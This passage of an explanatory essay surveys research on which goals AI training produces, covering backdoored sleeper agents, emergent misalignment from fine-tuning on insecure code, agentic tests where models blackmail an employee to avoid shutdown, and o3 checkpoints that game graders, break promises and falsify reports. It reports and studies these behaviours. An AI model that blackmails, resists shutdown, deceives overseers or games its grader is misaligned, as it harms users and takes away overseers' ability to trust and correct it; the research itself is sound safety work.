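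Belrose and Pope's comparison with memorization is also still proof that training is nothing like a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data. It doesn't show which goals training favours. Hubinger even draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that if networks favour compact strategies that explain a lot of data, they may favour scheming, which is one such strategy.

Both sides ended up asking for experiments. Hubinger cited his team's work on "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in their input. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. He first wrote that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong. A critic replied that the team had put the behaviour there on purpose, so its persistence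 was very weak evidence about whether scheming would arise by itself.

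## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data: the narrow rule or the broad one

Counting goals could not settle which ones training favours, but researchers can test this more directly with language models. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. If those examples all concern one subject, they fit both a narrow rule about that subject and many broader rules. Fine-tuning usually scores only the model's answers, so the data favour neither kind of rule. Researchers find out which rule a model has adopted by asking it about other subjects.

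### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for programming. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

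In the educational control, the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose. The assistant's answers still contain vulnerabilities, so exposure to vulnerable code alone cannot explain the harmful answers elsewhere. But the user's request changes which rules fit the data.

| Rule | Insecure code, no reason given | Insecure code, requested for teaching | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Help the user" | removed | fits | fits |
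| "Harm the user" | fits | removed | removed |
| "Write insecure code" | fits | fits | removed |

Someone teaching a class about vulnerabilities needs code that has them. The request therefore makes the data consistent with "help the user", which the original data had ruled out, and rules out the plain version of "harm the user". The data still fit an assistant that is waiting for a better opportunity to do harm, like Carlsmith's schemers, because it would also help the teacher.

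The narrow rule "write insecure code" fits both datasets. If the models had learned only that rule, they would have answered general questions the same way after training on either. Their answers differed, which suggests that they also learned something about the assistant's attitude to the user. But the control does not explain why they did, since the narrow rule was enough to fit the original data.

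### Why not misbehave only here?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on other narrow datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In a later paper, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. On this view, models can learn the narrow rule of misbehaving only on the training task, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to find the broad rule first.

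*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support. It tested 29 schedules for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, on one model and one subject. None improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss similar or lower. But every schedule used the same examples, so the result does not rule out reaching the narrow rule by adding other data. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless examples prevents the harmful behaviour from spreading. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of this disagreement to differences in the tests, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate of misalignment.

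Models do not simply adopt the rule "misbehave everywhere" either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. They collected 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activity on each question and measured how far it was from the average for the training questions. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

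The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.07 without the harmful fine-tuning. The method somewhat overstates the relationship for single questions, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. Even so, the models seem to have learned something between the narrow rule and the broad one. Their misbehaviour decreased with distance, much as people's ratings did in the number game when the examples were a cluster of similar numbers.

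The format of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Li, Dai and colleagues found that datasets in code format produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average than conversational datasets with the same content. One of the datasets consists of unpopular tastes, and training on it can also produce emergent misalignment. In the conversational version, the user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. The difference between formats fits the researchers' account, because general questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code. It also suggests that the original insecure code was a relatively weak way to produce the effect.

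### What pretraining makes cheap

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters from the pretraining text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, fine-tuning on insecure code could produce a malicious assistant just by raising the probability of a kind of character the model learned to simulate in pretraining.

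A simplicity bias would then favor the broad rule. Suppose it takes ten bits to pick out "malicious assistant" from the characters a model has already learned, and five more to add "but only when writing code". If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the broad rule is 32 times as probable as the narrow one. But models also learn what insecure code looks like during pretraining. If "write insecure code" took only eight bits, that narrow rule would be four times as probable as the broad one. Nobody has measured these lengths, so we don't know whether the broad rule is actually shorter.

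*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports some evidence for such characters inside the models. OpenAI used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into interpretable features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several "misaligned persona" features became more active. Strengthening one of them made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Some reasoning models also wrote, while working out an answer, that they were playing a "bad boy persona". A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment, so the original assistant, like the harmful character, seems easy to select.

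In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on archaic names for birds answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even on other subjects. The data fitted a narrow rule about birds, but they also fitted the broader rule of writing like someone from that period. As with insecure code, the broad rule describes who might have written the examples, though this case involves no malice.

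*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. The model would then mainly lose the restraints on its old behaviour rather than adopt a new character. The control results are hard to explain this way, since fine-tuning on secure code should also cause some erosion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that emergent misalignment also occurs in models that never had safety training. Erosion also doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the bird names made the model old-fashioned rather than unsafe. It may still add to the effect in models that have had safety training.

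Li, Dai and colleagues also object to the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with models that they had only instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. Only the fine-tuned models consistently behaved worse on questions closer to the training data. For the instructed models the average correlation was −0.08, and the researchers concluded that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a switch of persona. But that average combines a strong negative correlation in one model (−0.66) with a strong positive one in another (+0.69). An instruction to be evil also precedes every question, whatever its topic, so one would not expect its effect to fade with distance from a dataset that the model has never seen. The persona explanation could still account for the pattern in the fine-tuned models if fine-tuning selects a character that some questions evoke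 more strongly than others.

Li, Dai and colleagues' evidence against a single "misalignment direction" is harder to answer. This direction is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes misaligned answers, and researchers can remove it while a model is running. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers to 4.48 per cent of the standard test questions. Removing the direction extracted from that model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent. Removing instead the direction extracted from the same base model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* had found that different harmful datasets change a model's weights in similar ways. Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, but not for advice and insecure code. "Malicious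 assistant" may therefore stand for several hypotheses, each easily learned from a different kind of data.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Pretraining is hard to vary because it is expensive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, instead added a short stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that described and explained an assistant's values. The first copy's documents said that the assistant prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, while the second copy's said that it prefers the same cheeses because of their place in American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie.

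The cheese data fit both values, as well as the narrow rule of having certain tastes in cheese. The first model went on to prefer affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had seen the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The documents therefore affected what the models learned from the fine-tuning, much as the first training stage did for the maze agents.

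This is the clearest case here of pretraining-style data determining which member of a version space a model adopts, because the models were then fine-tuned on the same examples. But each model's documents explicitly linked cheese to a value, whereas ordinary pretraining text rarely explains why an assistant should behave as its developers want.

### Good behaviour that spreads

If harmful behaviour can spread from a narrow dataset, good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote realistic conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. In one, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant has cited but nobody can find, and a good answer withdraws the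 claim. These conversations made up 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the usual training data made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

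The narrower test used only conversations about health, which would fit a rule such as "be careful and honest about medicine". But the model also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the comparison model's 0.136. Its gain on a set of questions from the work on emergent misalignment (0.877 against 0.840) was small and could be due to chance.

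The team also kept the conversations from all subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the 15 traits. This version showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while the original rewards significantly improved results on seven. The conversations were therefore not enough without rewards that favoured the traits, because "be generally helpful" otherwise fitted the training as well as any broader goal did.

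More frequent refusals do not seem to account for the improvement. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations, but when the team compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations with users, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognize tests, although the average improvement there was smaller, at 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may depend on some of the same underlying traits as the training. The study is therefore good evidence that honesty about medicine carries over to honesty about code, but weaker evidence about behaviour unrelated to the 15 traits.

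They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and compared it with a version from before any reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Fall in score, earlier version | Fall in score, after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

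Both models became much worse at medicine, but the harm spread far less in the one that had received beneficial training. The same data led that model towards something closer to "give bad medical advice" and the other towards "give bad advice". As in the mazes, what a model learned from a dataset depended on its earlier training. The comparison does not show that the 15 traits were responsible, because any long course of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

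### Cases and reasons

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that good behaviour does not always spread even to similar situations. The study used fictional scenarios in which a model acts as an autonomous agent and has an opportunity to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an employee who is about to shut it down, sabotaging a rival's research, or framing someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

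The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always made the right choice. That lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses in which the assistant again always made the right choice but also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

An assistant that turns down an opportunity without discussing it may have ethical objections or may only have ignored the opportunity, so both rules remain in the version space. When the response includes reasons, the model has to predict them as well, and "ignore the opportunity" no longer fits. This extra data does not remove every unwanted rule, since a model could learn to write ethical explanations without being guided by them in a new situation.

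In the most efficient dataset, which looked less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

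Unfamiliar data are not better in themselves, because the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the kind of situation. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than before training.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to pretraining. Nearly all the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. When given a dramatic situation and tools to act with, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In one experiment, further training on documents about the constitution and on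 stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues compared documents that stated five rules with documents that also explained them, and with equally long documents that split them into many more detailed rules. Both explanations and detailed rules reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into a justification for harm. For one model, the share of such reasoning fell from 20 to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with detailed rules.

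These successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from a company that has tried many such methods on its own models.

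The contrast with insecure code may arise partly because some examples conflict more than others with what a model already does. A helpful assistant would not write vulnerable code for an unsuspecting user, so every harmful example conflicts with its existing character. Claude Sonnet 4 already declined the bait in 78 per cent of the tests, so examples of declining would mostly match its existing behaviour and leave it little to learn, as with the maze agents that already went to red objects. This would also explain why richer answers helped, since they gave the model something new to predict. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly.

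### When the answer is always A

In August 2026, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar published a language-model version of the coin game in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and always put the correct one at A. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families, rewarding correct answers. During training, a model would earn the same rewards by following "choose the correct option" or "choose A". Like "C" and "R", neither rule is more general than the other, and they lead to different choices only when the correct option is not at A.

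On new questions with the options in random order, many of the models kept choosing A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the answers right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled options got 67 per cent right. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided this, but size did not fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time despite being larger than some of the models that did better.

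The order of training may have favored the rule "choose A". In the first stage, the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Word problems are hard for a small model to solve this way, but choosing A always works. By the time the models could write out their reasoning, they may already have been getting nearly every reward by choosing A. A strong model could solve more of the problems from the start, so the shortcut would have added less to its reward. Mishra and colleagues did not vary the stages, so this explanation is a guess.

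The models also favoured A on other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the Qwen2.5-1.5B models trained with the answer at A chose A between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for those trained on shuffled options. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, two of the three models trained with the answer at A still chose A on about 84 per cent of those questions.

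### Where "goal" is too strong

"Choose A" predicts these answers well, but it is better described as a habit than a goal. When Mishra and colleagues gave the model a choice between honest work and something harmful, it chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when that option was at A, and never when the same text was at B. The option's position, rather than a desire for harm, explains those choices. Models also often worked out the right number and then chose A anyway, in one case after explicitly rejecting it. For Qwen2.5-3B, a check of the final number in the reasoning found this kind of mismatch in 19 per cent of answers, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66 per cent, so the true extent is uncertain. In the mismatched answers, the model did not use its reasoning to choose, whereas an agent with a goal would use what it had worked out to reach that goal.

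Emergent misalignment is a less clear case. The harmful answers cover many subjects, which a habit of writing insecure code would not explain. Yet Li, Dai and colleagues found that adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change how harmful the answers were. Depending on the model, scores for versions of the same question differed by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100. If the models had a settled goal of harming people, meaningless additions should not affect their answers so much. A safer interpretation is that fine-tuning made these models disposed to answer as a malicious character would, and that the wording of the question affects how strongly this disposition shows.

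The goal the model pursues in the blackmail tests comes from its instructions. In one scenario, its instructions are to serve American interests, and it reasons that it cannot do so once it is shut down. Training on ethical advice left that goal in place but changed the means the model would accept. The cheese experiment comes closest to a learned goal, because each model applied a value to things that were not in its fine-tuning data. But those models only stated preferences and opinions, and did not have to act on them.

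## OpenAI's o3 checkpoints: serving the user or the grader

Developers want language models to serve their users, but in reinforcement learning the rewards come from a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. The grader may run tests on a program, or it may be another model that predicts how people would rate an essay. As long as the grader approves exactly the answers users want, "serve the user" and "please the grader" both fit the training data. Like "C" and "R" in the coin game, they lead to different behaviour only when something changes, for instance when the grader makes a mistake.

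The table compares these goals with a narrower one under three kinds of training. The comparison assumes that the model correctly predicts what the grader will approve.

| Goal | Coding tasks with correct tests | Coding tasks with some wrong tests | Correct tests, plus essays scored by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serve the user" | fits | removed | fits |
| "Pass the tests" | fits | fits | removed |
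| "Please the grader" | fits | fits | fits |

A test that demands a wrong result rewards code the user doesn't want, so it removes the intended goal from the version space. Training on essays removes "pass the tests", because that goal gives no guidance on how to write an essay. "Please the grader" fits all these rewards and would fit any others. In Popper's terms, the claim that rewards go to answers the grader approves has no potential falsifiers, because it is true by definition. Training can correct a model's beliefs about what the grader approves, but no reward can count against the goal of getting that approval.

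Reinforcement learning is less strict than candidate elimination, as the agent that kept collecting useless shields showed. If one test in a thousand is wrong, a model that serves the user loses at most about a thousandth of its reward, and training may not change it.

### Motivations that earn full reward

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe this competition in their behavioral selection model. They call a tendency to favour actions that the system expects to bring about some result a motivation. Rewards strengthen whatever produced the rewarded actions, so a motivation gains influence if acting on it leads to reward. Three kinds of motivation can earn full reward even from a flawed grader:

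- The system seeks reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as the grader's approval.
- The system schemes, earning reward so that it can pursue a long-term goal after training.
- The system has a patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the rating model elsewhere.

A schemer, a reward-seeker and a patchwork of narrow drives can all earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on a prior. In this model, the prior covers every influence other than reward, including what the system learned in pretraining. Some of these influences conflict. Counting arguments favour scheming, because many long-term goals lead to it. A reward-seeker can think faster than a schemer, because it doesn't have to work out how reward serves a further goal. A patchwork of narrow drives is faster still, but it takes more parameters to store and offers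 little help with an unfamiliar task.

A model that pursues the intended goal usually earns slightly less than full reward, because graders make mistakes. It can keep that goal anyway, because training stops well short of the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Many models finish training without trying the tricks that would exploit their grader, so training never rewards those tricks.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

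To find out which goal a model has adopted, researchers need a case where it believes the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Describing such a case in the prompt is unreliable, because a model that suspects a test may side with the user to please a grader. When a prompt asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for an odd number but included a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4. But the later GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote code in the style users preferred.

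Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed before testing them (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks. The documents described the preferences of two parties, such as the grader and the users. None of them showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

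Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of programming style. In the language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop. The first copy read that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

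If the rates are 80 and 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that follows users, and zero for a model that simply likes comprehensions and uses them equally often in both copies. To average over several tasks, the team compared log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of rates, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

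The team used two parties with conflicting preferences because an earlier version of the experiment, with only one party, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply and started using comprehensions, so its behaviour changed while its goal stayed the same.

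### Checks on models with known goals

The method should give the right answer for a model whose goal researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the openly available model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

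On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users on every set. That is plausible, but it means that the sign of a gap may not show which way training moved the model.

A second check used two models that the team had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded them for passing coding tests, and both had learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original gpt-oss-120b. It was 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had already judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed the training more deeply.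 The invented documents did not mention altering tests, so both models seem to have learned something broader than altering test files.

### A gap that grew with training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run trained the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering three matters of style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

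On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three pairings where the documents set the grader against another party. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 in each. Pairings without the grader changed much less, although one of them, users against European law, also had a 0.98 probability of some increase. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

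The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a program and can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
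|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint's only goal were to finish tasks, both copies would have broken the promise about equally often. If its only goal were to obey OpenAI's leadership, the copy told that the leadership demands honesty would have broken it less often. The result counts against both explanations. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

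OpenAI had found related changes in the same run by reading the models' written reasoning. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Reasoning about rewards and oversight also became more common on ordinary capability tests. It did so even in a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

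### From a grader gap to an adopted goal

"Please the grader" predicts the late checkpoint's promise-breaking well, so it is a good candidate for the goal the model adopted. Several things could still weaken the inference from a gap to a goal.

The documents may change more than beliefs. On a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a known party did what that party wanted in about 70 per cent of cases before reading the documents and in between 37 and 46 per cent afterwards, though they still favoured that party about three times as often as either alternative. Redwood's altered gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but after the documents it did so only 2 per cent of the time, no more than the original model. In the honesty experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention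 to honesty.

Comparing two copies cancels any side effect that both share, but not one that makes documents about the grader more effective than documents about users. Such an effect could grow during training. For example, a model with more reinforcement learning might find it more believable that graders care about quotation marks than that OpenAI's leadership does. The team asked early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed. Ratings fell slightly and about equally for all parties, but the team considers this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it learned from it.

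Better recall explains part of the growth. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the task sets, about 1 per cent from the early checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences, compared with about 11 per cent from the late checkpoint. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the probability that the gap grew was still at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each set, so the comparison rests on few cases.

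A gap in programming style is also weak evidence about the model's loyalty. A model that wants to serve users might follow the grader's preferred style of quotation marks because it doubts that users care. The honesty test is stronger evidence because the model believed that OpenAI's leadership objected to what it did. But that test covers only two tasks, and the whole result comes from a single training run.

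The team treats reward-seeking as a tendency that a model can have in some settings and not others. The uneven gaps support this view, and they fit a mix of drives at least as well as a single governing goal. Evidence from inside another model also supports it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented its grader internally during training, and that suppressing this representation lowered its reward. According to a passage from Anthropic's report, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the suppression mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and did not noticeably increase misaligned behaviour.

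Even a clear preference for the grader would not show why the system has it. A schemer that needs good grades to reach a long-term goal would show the same preference as a system that wants good grades for their own sake. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the second motive more likely for current models. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagrees that the late o3 checkpoint is simply trying to earn reward on each task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Developers could try to tell the two motives apart by credibly offering high reward for an act that would lead them to retrain the system. A system that cares only about reward would accept, while one that wants to keep its influence would have a reason to decline.

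The method may also stop working on more capable models. In the same discussion, one of the researchers said such models might recognize invented documents as false.

### When both goals earn the same reward

If the grader never makes mistakes, reward does not distinguish between serving the user and pleasing the grader. The research group Geodesic uses toy models to show how the starting point can then determine the outcome. Suppose a system has several ways of responding and chooses way i with probability πᵢ, which depends on an adjustable score θᵢ. The probabilities are proportional to e^(θᵢ). Each training step changes the score by an amount proportional to

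πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the reward for responding in way i and r̄ is the current average reward. The second factor is the same for two ways that earn equal rewards. The first is larger for whichever is already more common, so that one gains more at each step and its lead grows.

For example, suppose a system initially helps the user for the user's sake in 20 per cent of attempts, helps in order to please the grader in 10 per cent, and fails in 70 per cent. Helping earns a reward of 1, whatever the motive, and failing earns 0. By the time failures have fallen to 1 per cent, the first motive accounts for about 92.5 per cent of attempts and the second for 6.5 per cent. The odds between them have risen from 2:1 to about 14:1, although both were always rewarded equally. A Bayesian learner would have kept the odds at 2:1, because both motives predict the same rewards.

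These two motives succeed equally often in training, so a developer who watched the rewards could not tell whether a system had started with more of the first or the second. Geodesic's version of this example includes a misaligned motive that succeeds in training but fails elsewhere, and in that version the starting proportions determine how the finished system behaves outside training. As in the mazes with coloured shapes, the starting point is part of the inductive bias.

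Real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, so chance can have the same effect as a head start. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs from an even start settled on one way and some on the other, depending on what the system happened to try first.

A head start protects a behaviour less when the rewards differ. In another example, honest work succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and a trick that fools the grader always succeeds. A system that initially tries the trick only rarely will first learn to work honestly. Once honest work is common, the trick's extra reward has more effect, and with enough further training the system switches to the trick. Geodesic notes that the exact course of training depends on how the toy model turns scores into probabilities, and that none of this proves language models behave this way.

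### Traits that rise without a reward of their own

A motive or habit can also spread because it tends to occur in successful answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes between generations. Its opening example is the male widowbird's long tail, which spreads because females prefer it, though it does not help the male in other ways.

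For a language model, the members of the population are possible answers. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it lacks it, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, which averages 1 because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The new level of the trait is the average of ωs, so the change is

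ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 30 per cent of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a step makes these answers 7 per cent more probable on average and the others 3 per cent less probable. The covariance is then 0.3 × 1.07 − 0.3 = 0.021, and the share rises to 32.1 per cent. The full equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], for traits whose score can change while the answer stays the same, such as a pattern of activity inside the network.

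Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on the quality of an answer, but a trait more common among good answers still rose during training, and one more common among bad answers fell. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The share of suggestions that were right ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across runs, and only correct answers earned a reward. Changes in how far the model followed wrong suggestions closely matched the running total from the equation.

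The equation follows from the definition of an average and holds for any update, so that match shows only that researchers can estimate the covariance well enough from samples to follow a trait through training. Calculating ω requires the model from after the step, so researchers cannot use the equation to forecast which traits will rise. They also need a way to score the trait, and a motive is hard to score when serving the user and pleasing the grader lead to the same answer.

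### Why varied training might favour the grader

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, proposes a reason why reasoning about the grader would tend to occur in successful answers and spread from task to task. Its toy model divides answers into those where the system thinks about what earns reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the share of the first kind, a their rate of success and b the success rate of the rest. The expected reward is

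J = pa + (1 − p)b.

Training can raise J by changing p or by improving either rate of success. If each of the three numbers has its own adjustable log-odds, following the gradient of J changes these log-odds in proportion to

- p(1 − p)(a − b) for the share p,
- pa(1 − a) for the success rate a,
- (1 − p)b(1 − b) for the success rate b.

Reward-seeking spreads as long as it works better than the local skill, and each improves faster the more the system uses it. If reward-seeking is rare at first, it has little time to spread before the local skill catches up and removes its advantage.

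The variety of tasks matters because learning in one can transfer to others. Suppose there are N equally similar training environments, and learning to think about reward in one has a fraction c of its effect in each of the others. This multiplies the first rate of change by K = 1 + (N − 1)c. Local skills may transfer less, since knowing how to sort a list helps little with writing a poem.

A simplified case shows the effect of this. Let thinking about reward always succeed (a = 1), let local skills start at b = 0.2 and not transfer at all, and let c = 0.1. Dividing the first rate of change by the third leaves Kp/b, and integrating gives

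F(p_end) − F(p_start) = K[F(b_end) − F(b_start)], where F(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − (1 − x)/x.

With one environment, reward-seeking that starts at a 1 per cent share rises only to about 1.1 per cent by the time local skills reach 99 per cent success. Adding environments increases K, which raises the final share.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to reach half of all answers |
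|---|---|
| 1% | 94 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 |

If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, roughly ten times as many environments can therefore offset this. The essay's simulations show the same kind of relation, with a nearly straight line on log-log axes. But if local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, both rates would grow by the same factor in the simplified case, and the share would stay at about 1.1 per cent regardless of the number of environments.

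The essay acknowledges that its model makes other strong assumptions. The model sorts every answer into one of two kinds, adds up transfer effects linearly, and does not let local skill help a system that is thinking about reward. A commenter objected that the model ignores the effort that reward-seeking takes. If a system needs the local skills anyway, also reasoning about the grader may not be worth it. Another point in the discussion is that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

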